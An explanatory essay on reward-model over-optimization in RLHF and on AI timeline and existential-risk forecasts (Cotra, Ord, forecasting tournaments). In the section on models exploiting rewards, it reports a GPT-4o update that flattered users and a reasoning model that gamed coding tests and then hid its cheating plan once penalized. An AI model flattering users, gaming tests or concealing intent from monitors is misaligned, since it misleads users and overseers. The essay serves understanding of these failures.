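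Quantilizers are only as safe as the ordinary distribution, and Taylor showed they do badly in repeated games. If an AI picks from the top 1% three times in a row and each choice affects the next, the factor of 100 can become a million. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

### Reasons for caution

The blogger nostalgebraist complained in *on learning to summarize* that the people who judged the final summaries were apparently the same ones whose preferences had trained the reward model, so they would be expected to like the results. He also doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary. If a single word is wrong, as in "Paris, the capital of Canada", labelers could mark it, and the model could learn from that directly.

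Stiennon and colleagues did not compare their method with having labelers spend the same amount of time writing good summaries for a model to imitate, because that would have cost too much. A draft for the *Alignment Newsletter*, posted in the discussion *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, said that beating Reddit users' summaries did not make the model superhuman, since those summaries varied in quality. The draft's main lessons were that good data matters a great deal and that even a very large model's reward is not safe to optimize without limit.

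The most important limitation for alignment is that the labelers could read the post and judge the summary themselves, so they could easily see that the extreme summaries were bad. On harder tasks, a reward model may learn to favor work that only looks good, and people may not notice. Even summaries become hard to check when the text is long. In the same discussion, one reader called OpenAI's later book summaries "extremely accurate" but complained that the one of *Frankenstein* missed the moral. That summary's first sentence also mistakenly says that Mary Shelley, the novel's author, rescues a stranger from a sledge.

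Stiennon and colleagues knew about this problem and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate other systems' work. Debate, which Christiano was also studying that year, is one such proposal.

### From summaries to ChatGPT

OpenAI soon used the method for much more than summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3, using requests that customers had typed into an OpenAI website. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers from different models. Labelers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from the text provided, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for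 GPT-3.

The paper partly answers nostalgebraist's first complaint, since labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. But Ouyang and colleagues noted that the model had learned mostly the preferences of their labelers and researchers, not "human values" in general.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained by much the same method on conversations.

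### Measuring over-optimization

Tracing how over-optimization develops takes a great many human judgments. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized against those models, and scored the results with the gold model.

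Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For picking the best of n answers, the gold score followed

R = d(a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the formula was R = d(a − b·log d), which bends down more gently. Gao and colleagues found the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

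Larger reward models had a smaller b, so one could optimize against them further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Increasing the size of the model trained against them did not make it over-optimize any sooner, at least for the two sizes tested.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. If the model's errors were well-behaved random noise, a higher score would still bring some improvement, though less than the score indicated.

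One result casts doubt on the KL penalty used in the 2020 method. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

Researchers have looked for ways around the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models so that an error in one counts for less. Other developers dropped the separate reward model and trained directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that quality still rises and then falls with this approach, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits it.

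In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Raising the KL divergence beyond about log M therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which is like choosing from ten times as many summaries. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, but the formula fit experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well.

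### Models that exploit their rewards

All these laws describe errors a model runs into because training favors high scores. Gao and colleagues warned that the laws might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward, which theirs were not. They also left out a separate problem, the gap between what labelers choose and what people really want.

That gap caused a public failure in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. People had approved of the individual answers, so predicting their approval more accurately would not have solved the problem.

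A month earlier, OpenAI researchers had reported behavior closer to deliberate manipulation in a reasoning model they were training on programming problems, with a reward for passing automatic tests. The model learned to make the tests pass without solving the problems, and often wrote out its plan to do so in its reasoning. When the researchers penalized such reasoning, the model learned to leave the plan out but kept cheating.

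## Estimates of AI timelines and existential risk

The importance of failures like these depends on when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world, and on how likely it is to cause a disaster humanity can't recover from. People published numerical estimates of both in 2020. MIRI's newsletters included four items about the pace of AI progress, but not the year's two most detailed works, Cotra's draft report on timelines and Ord's book on existential risk.

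### Four items on the pace of progress

Agent57, which MIRI noted in April, beat a human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard set. In 2016, AI Impacts had asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform professional game testers on every Atari game without game-specific knowledge. Their median estimate was about nine years, but it took less than four.

In a paper that MIRI reported in July, Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to train a model to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Doubling chips' computing power per dollar every two years would have cut the cost only 11-fold over the same period.

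In September MIRI linked a LessWrong thread in which 14 people had drawn probability curves for when human-level AI would arrive. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* combined them, giving more weight to forecasts with more votes, and got a median of June 2047 and a most likely date of November 2033. Individual medians ran from 2030 to after 2100, partly because people were forecasting different things. One forecaster required an AI that made no "silly" mistakes, while Rohin Shah forecast transformative AI. Those who thought larger successors to GPT-3 might be enough for human-level AI typically placed that possibility between 2023 and 2033.

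The December item was a forecasting tournament with $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) divided the money among three rounds of questions, the best forecasters overall and an essay contest. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The crowd did poorly, with an average score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site. A score of zero is no better than spreading one's bets evenly. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Prieto doubted that some of the other measures were very informative about AI, such as the list of top supercomputers, which mostly contains machines that run scientific simulations.

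### How Cotra's estimate works

Cotra asked when a project would be able to afford the compute to train a "transformative model", one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies were running. That question is narrower than when transformative AI will arrive, but people can measure compute and its cost.

She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. Her evidence was the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible. It is less clear what counts as the compute used to "train" a brain, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the six answers she considered.

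The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs while growing up. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. She raised this figure a great deal because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a figure that low would have made it quite likely that existing projects had already used enough compute. The evolution anchor is based on the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode worm.

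Three more anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation as the brain for each "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words. The compute for training is then

compute per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

The horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It may be about a second for predicting the next word, and far longer for learning to do research. Cotra considered a short range of up to 1,000 subjective seconds, a medium range of up to a million (12 days) and a long range of up to a billion (32 years). Under the scaling laws she used, the number of data points grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon,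 but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six are much too low. Horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty.

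Next she projected how much compute people could afford. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double about every two years up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a cap she chose with the Manhattan and Apollo projects in mind. Better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the maximum saving as between tenfold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

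That is slower than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown had found. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra explaining that researchers can work directly on improving an image classifier's score, but not on improving a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Cotra also said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecasting model.

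### From an anchor to a date

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Suppose the compute requirement halves every 2.5 years, the middle of her range, and that US GDP, about $21 trillion in 2020, grows by 3% a year:

| | 2025 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training budget | $1 billion | $440 billion (at the cap) |
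| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| Saving from better algorithms since 2020 | 4 times | 1,000 times |
| Equivalent in 2020 FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10³⁴ |

On these numbers, the model becomes affordable in 2044. Cotra's own curves would give a somewhat later date because they flatten as they approach their limits.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her distribution for the compute requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. She could still get a usable forecast because affordable compute grows a thousandfold about every 12 years once spending reaches its cap, and faster before then. Being wrong about the requirement by a factor of a thousand therefore moves the date by about a decade.

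Combining all the anchors gave a probability of about 8% that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050. She thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, because regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck could cause delays, and its long-term probabilities too low, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

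### Revisions and objections

In 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from about 15% to 35%, and now gave 15% by 2030. Her main reason was that AI might not need to do almost everything a remote scientist can to be transformative. If it could automate most AI research, the resulting systems could soon do the rest, and it seemed possible for AI to learn to write code with short training horizons. She had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, because she had overlooked a better chip, large companies' discounts and more efficient use of the hardware. The Chinchilla result was a reason to expect later dates, since a model of a given size now seemed to need more data.

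In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on existential risks. The superforecasters expected spending to grow and hardware to improve much more slowly than Cotra did. When Hadshar put their median forecasts into Cotra's model, the chance that the compute to train transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date became around 2090. But the superforecasters had also predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and the actual cost had exceeded that by 2023.

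Cotra probably underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Hadshar cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute requirement had been halving about every nine months. If that rate held for a transformative model, with no limit on the total reduction, the date in the example above would move from 2044 to about 2034.

Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's whole method. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), largely an imagined dialogue, opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book had projected human-level AI for 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the compute AI needs depends on how people build it, and that the brain's computation is almost no guide to this because a machine need not use its resources as a brain does. Depending on the ideas behind the machine, a brain's worth of compute might achieve nothing or be far more than enough. He concluded that the anchors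 would be of little use in predicting when AGI would arrive even if Cotra had calculated them perfectly. He also thought, for separate reasons, that her dates were too late.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) he still found the method useful for setting rough limits. If people can eventually afford to train a huge model by brute force, better ideas should only bring the date forward. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody will build AI the way Cotra modeled, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's point about missing ideas, because the limit holds only if brute force would work at all. The limit is also loose, since Cotra's own model gave a 22% chance that nobody could afford the compute even by 2100.

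In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander credited Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and said that most of the assumptions her contemporaries challenged had held up. But he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible, and said most current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. So Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late, but faster progress in algorithms could explain the error without his broader claim that the brain is no guide to AI timelines.

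### *The Precipice*

In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how likely transformative AI was to turn out badly, which Cotra did not. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, or a permanent dystopia. A war that killed billions would not count if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

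Ord gave these estimates for the next hundred years:

| Risk | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

He warned that each estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. The estimates would have been higher if he had not allowed for the efforts he expected people to make against the risks.

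The evidence behind these numbers varies widely. Humanity has survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries, so the risk from them in any one century is probably small. No such record exists for AI. Ord started from surveys in which experts gave roughly an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century. He then argued that if such systems appeared, it should not be shocking if they ended up controlling the future instead of humans, especially since researchers who studied alignment found it very hard. If the AI has an even chance of arriving and the total risk from it is 1 in 10, then the chance of catastrophe given its arrival is about 1 in 5. The 1 in 5 figure is a judgment based on the arguments for AI risk.

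Ben Garfinkel, Ord's colleague at Oxford, questioned those arguments in an 80,000 Hours podcast that July. The classic versions often imagined a sudden jump from limited AI to a system far beyond human abilities. If capabilities grow gradually, people can notice failures in weaker systems and correct them. The classic versions also tended to treat making an AI capable and giving it good goals as separate jobs, so that someone might finish only the first. Garfinkel said developers in practice do much of both at once, because a system that behaves badly is often not useful. He still favored work on AI safety, but thought the case for it had received too little scrutiny. His argument lowers the 1 in 5 only to the extent that failures show up in time. Anyone could see how OpenAI's summarizers failed, but the failures were harder to see in the reasoning model that learned to stop writing down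 its plans to cheat.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were far less worried than Ord. Their median chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Part of it came from different timelines. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters defined transformative AI as global output growing by more than 15% in a year, and gave it only a 3.75% chance by 2070.

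The superforecasters' record on AI has since looked weak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that they gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later reached on three benchmarks, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. This is a stronger reason to distrust the superforecasters' timelines than their view of what happens once powerful AI exists, because no benchmark tests that view.

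Ord's 2024 essay *The Precipice Revisited* updated the book's risk estimates. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For AI, he saw changes that lowered the risk and others that raised it. Language models seemed to him more promising for alignment than the leading systems of 2020, which were game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, because language models absorb so much about human values from text. But companies were now racing each other, which added to the risk. The advantage he saw in language models is somewhat weaker now that developers again rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

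### Forecasts in 2026

Earlier arrival alone could at most double Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. If powerful AI were certain to arrive this century and the chance of catastrophe given its arrival stayed at 1 in 5, his estimate would rise to 1 in 5. It would rise further only if the chance of catastrophe given arrival also rose, for instance because people had less time to prepare.

Some recent forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive give nearly the same dates as forecasts from 2020. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, close to the years in Cotra's report and the LessWrong thread. But the panelists assumed this would happen by 2100, which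 makes their dates earlier than they would otherwise be. Their milestone is also different, since AI could be transformative in Cotra's sense while still falling short in a few professions.

Others have shortened their timelines considerably. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. Mathematics may be unusually favorable to AI, since a computer can check a proof, while the work in many jobs can't be checked as quickly or with as much certainty.

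The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, ten years earlier than the median Cotra gave in 2020 for transformative AI, even though full automation is probably harder to reach.
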